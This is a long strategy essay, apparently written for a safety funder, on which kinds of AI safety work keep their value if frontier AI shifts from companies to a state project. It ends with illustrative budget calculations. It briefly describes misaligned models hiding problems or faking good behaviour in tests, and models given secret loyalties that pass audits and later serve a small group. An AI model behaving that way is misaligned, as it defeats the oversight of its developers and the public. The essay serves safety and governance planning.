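Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company leaders and staff matter most. This is a reason for the foundation to favor fast, cheap methods that a company team can pick up, rather than a ten-year research program that pays off only under Plan A.

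In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a longer version of the scheme, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. It keeps the letters but changes some of the plans. Plan B, for example, now involves sabotaging China's AI program. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports a comparison of the plans by Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors. Under Plan A, the dangerous period between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over lasts about six years, and safety researchers do a million years of work in total. Under Plan D it lasts about a year, and they do 200 years of work. Lifland gives a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A and 25 percent under Plan D, with very little confidence in the exact numbers. But even if the work totals are wrong by a factor of ten, some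 research that makes sense under Plan A couldn't be finished under Plan D.

The co-authors disagree much more about what a few months are worth. Hamamoto reports that under Plan C, where the leading company slows down for a while, Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put it at roughly 70. Asked in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox why developers couldn't just fix each problem as it appeared, Kokotajlo said that a capable, misaligned model might hide the problem until it was too late to fix. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and those delays add up. Two funders who agree about the regime and the length of the lead could therefore still value the same nine-month project very differently if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

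The leading company may also have less lead time to use than Plan C assumes. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, predicted gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies. When the group checked its predictions for 2025, the gaps were closer to zero to two months, according to Hamamoto. With a gap that small, a well-meaning company is practically in Plan D unless its rivals slow down too.

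The US government could make American AI companies slow down by merging them or regulating them all at once. Their nearest competitor would then be abroad. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a national project could alarm China into racing harder or threatening sabotage, which might use up the time gained by the merger.

### How many builders have to adopt a result

Suppose, for illustration, that six companies build frontier AI and each has an 80 percent chance of adopting the monitor. If they decide independently, the chance that all six adopt it is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. A single national project that is equally willing would have an 80 percent chance of adopting it. If one developer without the monitor is enough to cause a disaster, the monitor is worth about three times as much under the national project.

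Real companies don't decide independently, because they copy one another and a regulator can give them all the same order, so the true gap is probably smaller. Having several builders also helps because at least one of six companies will almost certainly use the monitor, and the others can see how it works, whereas nobody uses it if the national project rejects it. This advantage matters more when the main danger comes from whichever company is far ahead, since that company might be one of the adopters.

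Shlegeris bases practical advice on the same distinction. If a single irresponsible company is well ahead, the responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research that the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, safety staff at a careless company should try to stop it from causing a catastrophe and leave research for general use to people elsewhere.

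Having fewer developers also makes it easier to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that if a national project had already absorbed the American companies, a later decision to slow down would need the agreement of fewer developers. *AI 2040* instead proposes that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. It relies on published research and strict regulation to keep them all safe, which would demand a lot of regulators.

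### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI's agenda describes four courses for AI development: *Light-Touch*, *US National Project*, *Threat of Sabotage*, and *Off Switch and Halt*. Under Light-Touch, companies stay in charge. Under US National Project, the US races to build superintelligence before any other country. Under Off Switch and Halt, countries would first build an off switch, the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then probably use it.

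The agenda marks how useful its most important questions are in each scenario. Six of them are at least moderately useful in all four:

- how much computing power frontier AI will need
- how to forecast what models will be able to do
- how to measure the American lead
- how to keep training methods secret
- how to respond to an AI emergency
- how to bring decision-makers to a common understanding of the risks

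Most of these questions are about finding out what is happening, which anyone in charge needs to know. The value of other questions depends on the scenario. Choosing safety research for AI systems to carry out is very useful to a national project and moderately useful under Light-Touch, but has no mark under the halt, when those systems shouldn't be running. How to reduce racing between American companies matters mainly while there are several of them.

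MIRI rates the four scenarios on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war and a lasting bad regime such as a global dictatorship. It prefers the halt because it rates the first three risks as low under that scenario and the last as middling. It rates loss of control, the risk that worries it most, as high under both Light-Touch and the national project, so that rating is the same whether companies or the government build the AI. It rates Light-Touch as worse for misuse and the national project as worse for war and dictatorship.

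The ratings rest on the argument that nobody can yet inspect an AI system's goals, and that a capable system could fake good behavior in tests. Solving these problems may take decades, and both companies and a racing government will reach superintelligence before then. The halt has to be international, because if one country stopped alone, the others would catch up and it couldn't hold out for long. MIRI's *Summary* accepts that a halt may not be politically possible yet and proposes building the off switch first, including monitoring of advanced chips and agreed rules for inspection. This would take years to set up, and countries could start without committing to use it.

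The case for a halt depends mostly on its premise about alignment. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view that a few careful months would probably be enough has much less reason to want one. There is also a serious objection from people nearly as worried as MIRI. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to an indefinite shutdown and says it might even be better than the plan it proposes. As Hamamoto explains, it decides against a shutdown because it expects such a deal to collapse within a decade or so, and alignment research would have made less progress in the meantime with no new models to study. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* added that if chips kept improving during the shutdown, the race that followed would be faster than the one before it.

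MIRI could reply that an imperfect halt is still better than the alternatives. The answer depends on how long an agreement between rival governments can last, and the record is mixed. Scott Alexander, defending the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), notes that the START nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

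### Control and political will are separate questions

Greenblatt and Shlegeris sort situations mainly by how much those in charge care about safety, whereas the previous section's two regimes differ in who is in charge. The examples don't support matching the two, with companies as careless and governments as careful, or the reverse.

| Who has the final say | Strong will to pay for safety | Weak will |
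|---|---|---|
| Companies | The leading company spends its lead on safety, as in Plan C. Costly methods find a user, but only if they are ready within months. | Ten worried employees have little computing power, as in Plan D. Only cheap methods that don't slow others down get used. |
| Government | A national project can turn back if the danger grows, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, or governments agree to go slowly, as in Plan A. Research that takes years can pay off. | A national project races a rival or fights a war. Outsiders have no access, and staff may have no time to try what outsiders publish. |

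The careful government project in the table would keep reassessing how hard alignment is and stay able to abandon rapid development, both of which Hastings-Woodhouse lists as priorities. *AI 2040* describes a reckless project in its Plan B. As Hamamoto recounts it, the president merges the major American labs into one project, other countries have no way to check what it is doing, and cyberattacks escalate into physical sabotage. The government has complete control of development but hardly any freedom to slow down, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand over to AI systems that may not be safe or to move toward war.

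Plan A is hard to classify by ownership. Astral Codex Ten describes existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, continuing to train and sell the models, but in monitored data centers and under a limit on capabilities that the American and Chinese governments raise together. No company is nationalized, but the regime is still state-led because the governments have the final say on what the companies may build.

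Political will can also change while control stays with the same developers. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in late July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that a law might make companies spend, say, 25 percent of their computing power on safety work that outsiders can see. Private companies would still build the AI, but the share for safety would be more than eight times what Shlegeris's ten employees have.

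The foundation therefore can't value a project from the odds of a government takeover alone. Those odds are quite useful for predicting access, hiring and the number of builders, but much less useful for predicting whether the builders would want the monitor or have time to use it. The clearance team's specialists, for instance, could be very valuable to a national project that listened to them and nearly powerless in one that didn't.

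The two questions aren't completely independent, though. Only governments can provide the years that Plans A and B call for, because a company that waits that long gets overtaken. But a government that takes control because it fears a foreign rival has a strong motive to hurry. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* says governments are more patient than companies, and expects fewer builders to mean fewer chances for a reckless release. It also expects a worse race between countries and more power in a few hands, and doesn't conclude which effect is larger. A funder would need evidence about the particular government and its reasons for stepping in before treating state control as a sign of more or less caution.

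## Which kinds of work keep their value across regimes

Suppose the US government merges the leading AI companies into a state project a year after the foundation's three teams start work. The project's engineers can download the monitor that the methods team published online, but two of that team's members are foreign citizens and may never be allowed to work on the project. The testing policy that the company-policy team wrote with one company's board no longer binds anyone, though the team could write another for the project within a month if its leaders wanted their help. The clearance team's specialists can start working on the project within days.

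Work can keep its value through a change of regime in two ways. A result *carries over* if the new people in charge can use it without help from whoever produced it. A team is *redeployable* if its members can do something useful for the new people in charge. Published methods usually carry over but gradually go out of date. People keep learning, but they need an employer and access to the models.

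Institutions are more fragile than either. A safety board or a testing agency is useful because of a legal power or an agreement between particular parties, and a takeover can cancel both. An institution can also keep its name and staff after losing the independence that made it useful.

A foundation could ask the company-policy team to publish its policy as a template, with the company's details removed, so that at least part of what the team knows would remain available without the team.

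### Alignment methods and interpretability

Companies and a state project could both use published alignment methods. In Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 plan for a US government AGI project, the safety department has a separate team for each research agenda, with Superalignment and Constitutional AI as examples. OpenAI and Anthropic developed these agendas as private companies. The plan includes Superalignment even though OpenAI has abandoned it and the team that worked on it no longer exists. This is only a plan, and a real project might make less use of published research.

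Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. A takeover might disrupt outside interpretability researchers' work less than the methods team's. Someone who rents a model from a company can send it prompts and read the answers, but usually can't see its internal computations. Outside interpretability teams therefore do much of their work on models that anyone can download, and could continue if the best models moved into a closed state project. A ban on publishing models would harm their work more, and a government could impose one without taking over any company.

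A state project might have a strong need for interpretability research. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring the project's technical staff to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting, before each major step. One way to make that argument is to show a thorough understanding of the model's internals. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If that doubt is correct, a project that followed the rule would have to pause until someone could write one, and published interpretability work would be an obvious place to start.

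### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and governments use them to decide what to worry about, but both can use the same tests quite easily. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the US government's testing center. Since the benchmark is published, AI companies can presumably run it too.

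Evaluation findings keep their value across regimes less well than the tests do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Companies were in charge of development throughout, so government secrecy can reduce the value of evaluation work well before a state takeover.

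Testers also need access to the model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, including UK AISI, which tests models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had dropped the request by October 11. Within about three weeks, an allied government's testers faced losing early access and were then allowed to have it back, without any change in the law. A small nonprofit would have had much less chance of getting the decision reversed.

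The foundation should therefore value a new test differently from a new testing team. A good test needs only someone willing to run it, while a team that depends on seeing models before release needs the government's tolerance whether companies or states lead development. The foundation should account for that dependence even when estimating the team's value under company-led development.

Existing tests may also be too easy. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that many covered tasks far below the level of a catastrophe, and proposed *limit evals*, which would check, for example, whether a model can guide an amateur through designing and using a biological weapon. These would be expensive, but both company and state projects would need them, so they are a good candidate for work that keeps its value under either. Their developers might have to keep the details secret.

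### Security and verification

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without help from their own government, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing weights. A state project would have at least as much to protect.

The value of a grant is only what it adds to what would have happened anyway. A state project could call on intelligence agencies that have guarded secrets for decades, so it would hardly need a foundation's advice about foreign spies, though a company might. For the foundation, ordinary weight security is therefore probably less portable than it looks, and closer to work that is useful mainly if companies lead.

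Protection against the project's own leaders is an exception. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, recommends security that holds even against senior executives, because they could demand access to a model without safeguards. Few executives would commission security against themselves, and an agency that looks for foreign spies may not think to do so.

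Better security could even do harm. The Threat of Sabotage scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch each other's progress and interfere. If one government made its project impenetrable, the others might decide to strike early.

Verification researchers study how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement about computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored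 facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

Governments would be the main users of verification work, whoever was building the AI. The obstacle is that no agreement exists for them to verify. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient today, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective. The value of this work therefore depends mostly on relations between governments, which the two-regime model leaves out.

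A state project could still be quite a good place for verification work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting it in a national laboratory outside the core project. The staff would need less demanding clearances and could work with foreigners, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they jointly tested ways to detect nuclear explosions. One design for programmable controls on chips might reach a convincing prototype after 18 months of concentrated effort, while RAND expected such mechanisms to take several years to develop and install. A team would therefore have to start long before negotiators needed the results.

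### Company policies, laws and regulators

Company leaders use safety policies to decide when to test a model and when to hold it back. Competition can make a policy ineffective even while those leaders stay in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. She also notes that companies' thresholds for action were often vague.

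Some of the contents would still be useful to a government. OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every twofold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training that includes better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's figure was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. A state project could quickly copy any of these rules, but not a company board's authority, which comes from the company's owners and charter. The independent board committees in the White House accord would therefore be much harder to transfer to a state project than the policies they are meant to oversee.

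A law can stay useful whether companies or states lead AI development if its wording covers both. A duty on companies that sell AI would not apply to a government project, but a duty on whoever trains a model above a certain size could apply to companies and governments alike, unless Congress made an exception. Executive orders are easier to issue than laws but also easier to revoke, as happened with Biden's reporting rules.

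The value of whistleblower protections depends on their wording. A 2013 US law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It could cover many people in a state project, since they might work for contractors. But experts disagree so much about AI risks that a whistleblower might be unable to prove that a danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This amendment might be hard to pass, but it would help staff at companies with government contracts now and staff of a state project later.

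Regulators depend on who sets their standards and who checks them. Under the June 2026 order on frontier models, the director of the NSA sets the classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party has the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the defense department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

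Government-funded testers would probably survive a government takeover of AI development better than any testing nonprofit. But they are only independent of the companies, and under a state-led regime they would also need to be independent of the government that pays them. The proposal would work best if companies build the models and the government checks them.

### Officials and new researchers

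Governments need people who understand AI to test companies' models, and would need many more to run a project of their own. In late 2026, the US government's testing center was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), even though the center is supposed to be independent.

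Meanwhile the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing program. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part. A specialist who had joined the Commerce Department to publish independent assessments might now do more good at the NSA, if they could get a security clearance. So experts in government can stay useful when their office loses its independence, as long as they can move to another one.

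The clearance team has some value while companies lead, because agencies that test models need cleared staff, though probably not many. A state project would need far more cleared staff, and quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project might draft most of the companies' employees, and so looks to nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI for independent members of the project's oversight board.

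Training new researchers should produce the people who are easiest to redeploy, because they haven't yet committed to an employer or a method. The evidence is mostly common sense plus a few cases. One is Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, which was designed for a government to use but came out of the Pivotal Fellowship, a mentored research program, while companies led development.

Time and eligibility limit what training programs can do. A newcomer needs years to become the kind of senior researcher the field lacks, and experienced researchers have to give up some of their own research time to supervise. A program that admits people from any country will probably find more talent, but fewer of its graduates could work for the American government. The foundation can't fully achieve both goals, so it should decide whether to fund a wider search for talent or a program whose graduates can work in government.

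### What a company could use from a plan for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse says there are four high-level priorities for a state project but lists only three: keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. A company could adopt all three, but it could stay able to abandon rapid development only as long as its investors and rivals allowed. Planning for what happens after AGI also includes questions for governments, such as how to use a decisive lead without provoking an attack.

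The plan also has seven safety features, which draw on expert interviews and precedents from other industries. No government has yet had an AGI project in which to try them.

| Safety feature | What it involves | Could a private company use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and when a model shows a listed capability. Urgent warnings go straight to the top. | Yes, apart from the direct line to the president |
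| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Longer pauses need more senior approval, and a safety case must come before a restart. | Yes, though rivals can overtake during a long pause |
| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems, with legal authority from Congress. | Partly. A company can create such a board, but without that legal authority |
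| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for failures in the safety measures. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. | Yes |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track foreign projects and plan for threats of war, theft of the model or an internal coup. | Mostly not, though it can plan for theft |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with international agreements. | Only as a supplier, for example a chipmaker |
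| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do, and staff prepare a list of safety work for them. | Yes |

With small changes, four of the seven features would work in a company. A foundation could pay a team today to write detailed versions of them and test them at a willing company. Hastings-Woodhouse modeled part of the audit feature on a team at Anthropic that tries to find failures in the company's own alignment techniques.

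The features wouldn't have the same effect under every regime. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a careless American competitor would ignore it. But fear of China might make the government just as reluctant to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore separates the geopolitics division from the teams building AGI, since builders who wanted to go faster would have a motive to exaggerate the enemy's progress.

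The emergency line depends most on existing government institutions. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on a cable system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A company could build a fast internal alarm but would still need someone in government to respond to it. Arranging for that response now would be useful in both regimes.

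### Safeguards against a seizure of power

In an *AI-enabled coup*, one person or a small group seizes a state by using AI in place of the many people a coup used to need. Forethought sees three sources of danger. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI systems that obey only those leaders. A developer could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it passes its tests but later secretly serves a particular person or group. And a few people could keep exclusive access to AI systems that plan, hack or design weapons better than any human expert.

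A secret loyalty could spread without many people knowing. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's engineers with AI systems and tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps build its successor, which inherits the loyalty, and years later the army buys a descendant that still has it.

The danger exists in both regimes, but Forethought thinks it is much higher with only one frontier project. With several developers, one company's AI can check another's. A single project's auditors would know far less than its developers, and the AI systems helping the auditors might have the same loyalty the auditors were looking for. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models, and the military would depend on one supplier. Forethought concedes that centralization could reduce racing and improve security, but recommends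 avoiding a single project unless other risks make one necessary. It also prefers partnerships with companies to nationalization.

Some of its safeguards would survive a takeover much better than others. A developer can use a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave, to forbid the model from helping anyone insert a secret loyalty. A state project could copy the spec, but its leaders could also delete that rule. Methods for finding secret loyalties should carry over well. Forethought wants researchers to build on a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues on auditing models for hidden objectives. But auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, which a leader with something to hide would refuse.

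Contract terms keep the least value when the regime changes. Forethought argues that they are hard to remove because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put a supplier under a lot of pressure. If the government builds the AI itself, there may be no supplier to insist on the terms.

A state takeover therefore raises the need for these safeguards while making it less likely that anyone will use them. In response to the objection that a would-be dictator will just remove them, Forethought argues that many such people are opportunists who would act only given a clear chance. It also points out that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to accept limits on everyone. This reason weakens once one group is in charge. Much of the work thus has to happen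 while companies lead, even though a large part of its value would come under a state-led regime.

The spread of hacking ability complicates Forethought's proposal that many independent groups have powerful AI so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage. The 2026 forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* argues that hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos model will soon reach other developers and eventually models that anyone can download. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Forethought partly anticipates this risk, and would share AI for planning and strategy widely but give hacking ability first to the people who defend critical systems.

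### Technical work isn't always portable

If technical work always carried over and governance work never did, the foundation could skip most of this assessment.

Not all technical work keeps its value across regimes. The NSA's classified test measures what a model can do and takes serious technical skill to build, but it is state-project work. An AI company can't study the threshold in advance, and a foreign tester can't use the test at all. If a later administration lost interest, the work would be of little use to anyone else.

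Pause protocols are a counterexample on the governance side. At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse adapts the rule so that even a junior engineer could halt a training run at a state AI project. An AI company could adopt the same rule now. Whether a company or a state runs the project, the rule requires a process that people can stop and managers who won't punish them for stopping it.

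Technical work is probably more portable on average, because most published code runs the same way for any owner. But the foundation will learn more by asking what a product requires of its users. The classified test requires a clearance, and a contract clause requires a buyer and a seller.

### From judgments to numbers

To compare the three teams, the foundation needs to score them on one scale. It could set 10 as the good its best company-policy grant did last year, so that a 5 means half as much good from the same spending. Each team then gets a low and a high estimate for each regime, with a written reason that a colleague can challenge. The estimates should count only what the team adds to what others would have done anyway. It would help if two people filled in the table separately before comparing answers.

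The table below uses invented, purely illustrative numbers. Nobody has measured the value of these teams.

| Team | Regime | Low to high | Middle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-policy | Private-led | 7–13 | 10 | Company leaders decide on releases, but competition may make them ignore advice. |
| Company-policy | State-led | 1–3 | 2 | The policies lose most of their readers, though the project may copy some testing and pause rules. |
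| Clearance | Private-led | 1–3 | 2 | There is no state project to join, but testing agencies can employ a few specialists. |
| Clearance | State-led | 4–20 | 12 | The specialists can start immediately, but they achieve little if the project's leaders ignore them. |
| Methods | Private-led | 6–10 | 8 | Several companies can use the monitor, and the team can test it on rented models. |
| Methods | State-led | 3–11 | 7 | Project staff can download the monitor, but may not bother, and the team gets no feedback. |

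The reasons are at least as useful as the numbers. For example, the clearance team in a state-led regime would be worth 20 if the project listened to the specialists and 4 if it didn't. With even odds of each, the expected value is (20 + 4) ÷ 2 = 12. Someone who thinks the project would probably ignore the specialists can lower that figure without disputing anything else in the table.

The company-policy team's two ranges are far apart, so its work clearly loses value when a government takes over. The methods team's ranges overlap so much that its drop in value from 8 to 7 may not be real.

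Under state control, the clearance team's range also overlaps with the methods team's, but both ranges reflect the same uncertainty about whether the project would listen. If it did, the clearance team would be worth 20 and the methods team 11. If it didn't, they would be worth 4 and 3. On these illustrative figures, the clearance team is worth more either way, though only slightly if the project doesn't listen.

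The rest of the example uses the middle figures and treats each team as representative of its kind of work. A *unit* is any fixed amount of the foundation's budget, and the values apply to the first units spent on each kind of work, before diminishing returns set in.

| Illustrative value per unit | Private-led regime | State-led regime |
|---|---|---|
| Company work | 10 | 2 |
| State-project work | 2 | 12 |
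| Portable work | 8 | 7 |

Portable work keeps seven-eighths of its value when a government takes over, while company work keeps a fifth. But portable work isn't the best choice in either column, so if the foundation knew for certain who would lead, it would spend its first unit on something else.

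## Dividing a budget when the odds can be estimated

Suppose the foundation is willing to put a number on the chance of a state-led regime. Call it *p*, so the chance of a private-led regime is 1 − *p*. The illustrative payoffs then give an expected value per unit for each kind of work:

- company work: 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*
- state-project work: 2(1 − *p*) + 12*p* = 2 + 10*p*
- portable work: 8(1 − *p*) + 7*p* = 8 − *p*

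Portable work is worth more than company work when 8 − *p* is greater than 10 − 8*p*, which means *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.286. State-project work is worth more than portable work when 2 + 10*p* is greater than 8 − *p*, which means *p* is above 6/11, or about 0.545. Between those two values, portable work is worth the most. At *p* = 0.4, for example, company work is worth 6.8, state-project work 6.0 and portable work 7.6.

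Published forecasts fall on both sides of the lower threshold. Metaculus's 23 percent favors company work, the IAPS forecasters' 28 percent is practically a tie, and the IAPS policy experts' 40 percent favors portable work. The IAPS interval of 11 to 61 percent includes all three answers. Each forecast defines state control somewhat differently from the payoff table, so the foundation shouldn't use any of them directly as its *p*. The example uses 0.4 from here on.

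### Constant and diminishing returns

If every unit of spending did as much good as the one before, the foundation should put its whole budget into portable work. Each unit moved from portable to company work would lose 0.8 points on average, no matter how many had already been moved. Uncertainty about the regime is not a reason to split the budget, because the expected values already include it.

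In practice, returns usually diminish. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* predicts that the first $10 million spent on alignment research will do more than the step from $100 million to $110 million. A simple model uses a square root, so that four times the money produces twice the value. Spending *x* units on work with expected value *v* then yields *v*√*x*, and one more unit adds roughly *v*/(2√*x*). The best division makes this marginal value equal for all three kinds of work, since otherwise the foundation could gain by moving a unit from one to another. This requires √*x* to be proportional to *v*, so *x* must be proportional to *v*².

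At *p* = 0.4 the squares are 46.24, 36 and 57.76, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 140 gives about 33 percent for company work, 26 percent for state-project work and 41 percent for portable work. The same calculation for other odds, again with illustrative values and rounded shares, looks like this:

| Chance of a state-led regime | Expected values (company, state-project, portable) | Best with constant returns | Shares with square-root returns |
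|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4, 4.0, 7.8 | All company | 48%, 11%, 41% |
| 0.4 | 6.8, 6.0, 7.6 | All portable | 33%, 26%, 41% |
| 0.6 | 5.2, 8.0, 7.4 | All state-project | 19%, 44%, 38% |

Changing the odds mostly shifts money between company work and state-project work and hardly changes the share for portable work, so two people who disagree about *p* could still agree on about two-fifths of the budget.

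Getting the shares exactly right also matters little. With 100 units to spend at *p* = 0.4, the best division yields 118.3 points and three equal parts yield 117.8, while putting everything into portable work yields only 76.

These results depend on how quickly returns fall. If spending *x* yields *v* times *x* to some power *a* below 1, each share is proportional to *v* raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*). The square root is the case where *a* = 0.5. If *a* is 0.8, returns fall much more slowly and the division becomes 31 percent company, 16 percent state-project and 53 percent portable. Nobody has measured *a* for this kind of work. The shortage of senior people suggests that returns fall quite fast for a large funder, who would soon run out of good team leaders. The square root also unrealistically makes the first few dollars the most productive, so every kind of work always gets some money.

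### What carries over from investing

Markowitz (1952) started from the same result in *Portfolio Selection*: an investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the security where it is highest. Markowitz thought this was a reason to reject maximizing expected return as a rule, because diversification is sensible and investors do it.

The replacement adds a second quantity, *variance*, the average squared difference between the actual return and the expected one. An investor should consider only *efficient* portfolios, those where no other portfolio offers more expected return without more variance, or less variance without less expected return. The choice among efficient portfolios depends on how much expected return the investor will give up for lower variance. A portfolio's variance depends on *covariance*, or how much the returns on its parts rise and fall together.

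In the two-regime example, the returns to company work and state-project work move in opposite directions, so a mix can eliminate the variance. If *w* is the share for company work and returns are constant, the mix yields 2 + 8*w* under companies and 12 − 10*w* under a state. These are equal when *w* is 10/18, or about 56 percent company work and 44 percent state-project work. That mix yields about 6.44 whoever leads, while either kind alone could yield as little as 2.

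The mix is a bad plan, though it sounds prudent, because portable work yields 8 under companies and 7 under a state, which is more than the mix yields in either case. Spreading money across opposite bets has no value in itself. A funder who looked only at variance would wrongly prefer the mix, because its yield is the same in both cases while that of portable work varies slightly.

A much better hedge is to put about 91 percent into portable work and 9 percent into state-project work, which yields 7.45 points in either regime. Compared with portable work alone, this split lowers the foundation's expected value by 0.15 points but raises its worst result from 7 to 7.45. A small amount of state-project work is enough because its value rises by 10 points if a state leads, while the value of portable work falls by only 1.

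Asking which projects would fail together is a useful habit to take from finance, but the statistics are harder to apply. Markowitz noted that his method is practical only if someone can form reasonable estimates of returns and covariances. Investors can use years of prices to do this, but nobody has a record of past changes in who builds frontier AI. Markowitz also assumed that a security's return doesn't depend on how much of it the investor holds. That assumption fails for a foundation that supplies half the money for a small field, because each of its grants affects the return.

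### Why hedge at all?

A foundation that wants the best expected outcome has no reason to give up even 0.15 points to hedge. If it hedges anyway, it could have any of several reasons, which justify different amounts of hedging.

One is plain dislike of risk. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that a donor can rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes. The donor counts the guaranteed minimum in full, then weights each possible improvement by less than its probability. Suppose the foundation squares the probabilities, as in one of Buchak's illustrations. Company work guarantees 2 points and has a 0.6 chance of 8 more, so it is worth 2 + 0.36 × 8 = 4.88. State-project work is worth 3.6 and portable work 7.36. The 91/9 mix carries no risk from the regime, so it keeps its full value of 7.45, which is the highest.

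Snowden (2019) replies in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when choosing for others. This is persuasive here because, if a point on the foundation's scale stands for some small cut in the chance of a catastrophe, that cut is worth as much to the people it protects under either regime. Buchak also accepts that even a cautious donor should give everything to the option with the higher expected value when the background risks are large and spread out enough, as they plausibly are with the future of AI. Risk aversion therefore looks like a weak reason for a single foundation to hedge, since its grants are a tiny part of what will decide the outcome.

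Diminishing returns are a much stronger reason to split a large budget, and this reason does not depend on risk. Even if the foundation were certain that companies would stay in charge, the square-root formula would give 60 percent to company work, 38 percent to portable work and 2 percent to state-project work.

Money may also have more leverage in one regime than in the other. A funder confident that a state project would listen to its safety specialists can use the high illustrative estimates, 20 for the clearance team and 11 for the methods team, and should switch from portable to state-project work at *p* = 0.4 instead of 0.545. A funder confident that it wouldn't should use the low estimates, 4 and 3, and switch only at about 0.86. The first funder can therefore think a state-led regime is less likely than not and still fund the clearance team first, because that grant has the highest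 expected return and not as a hedge. The payoffs should already include this leverage, so a funder who also raises *p* because a government project would be so important counts it twice.

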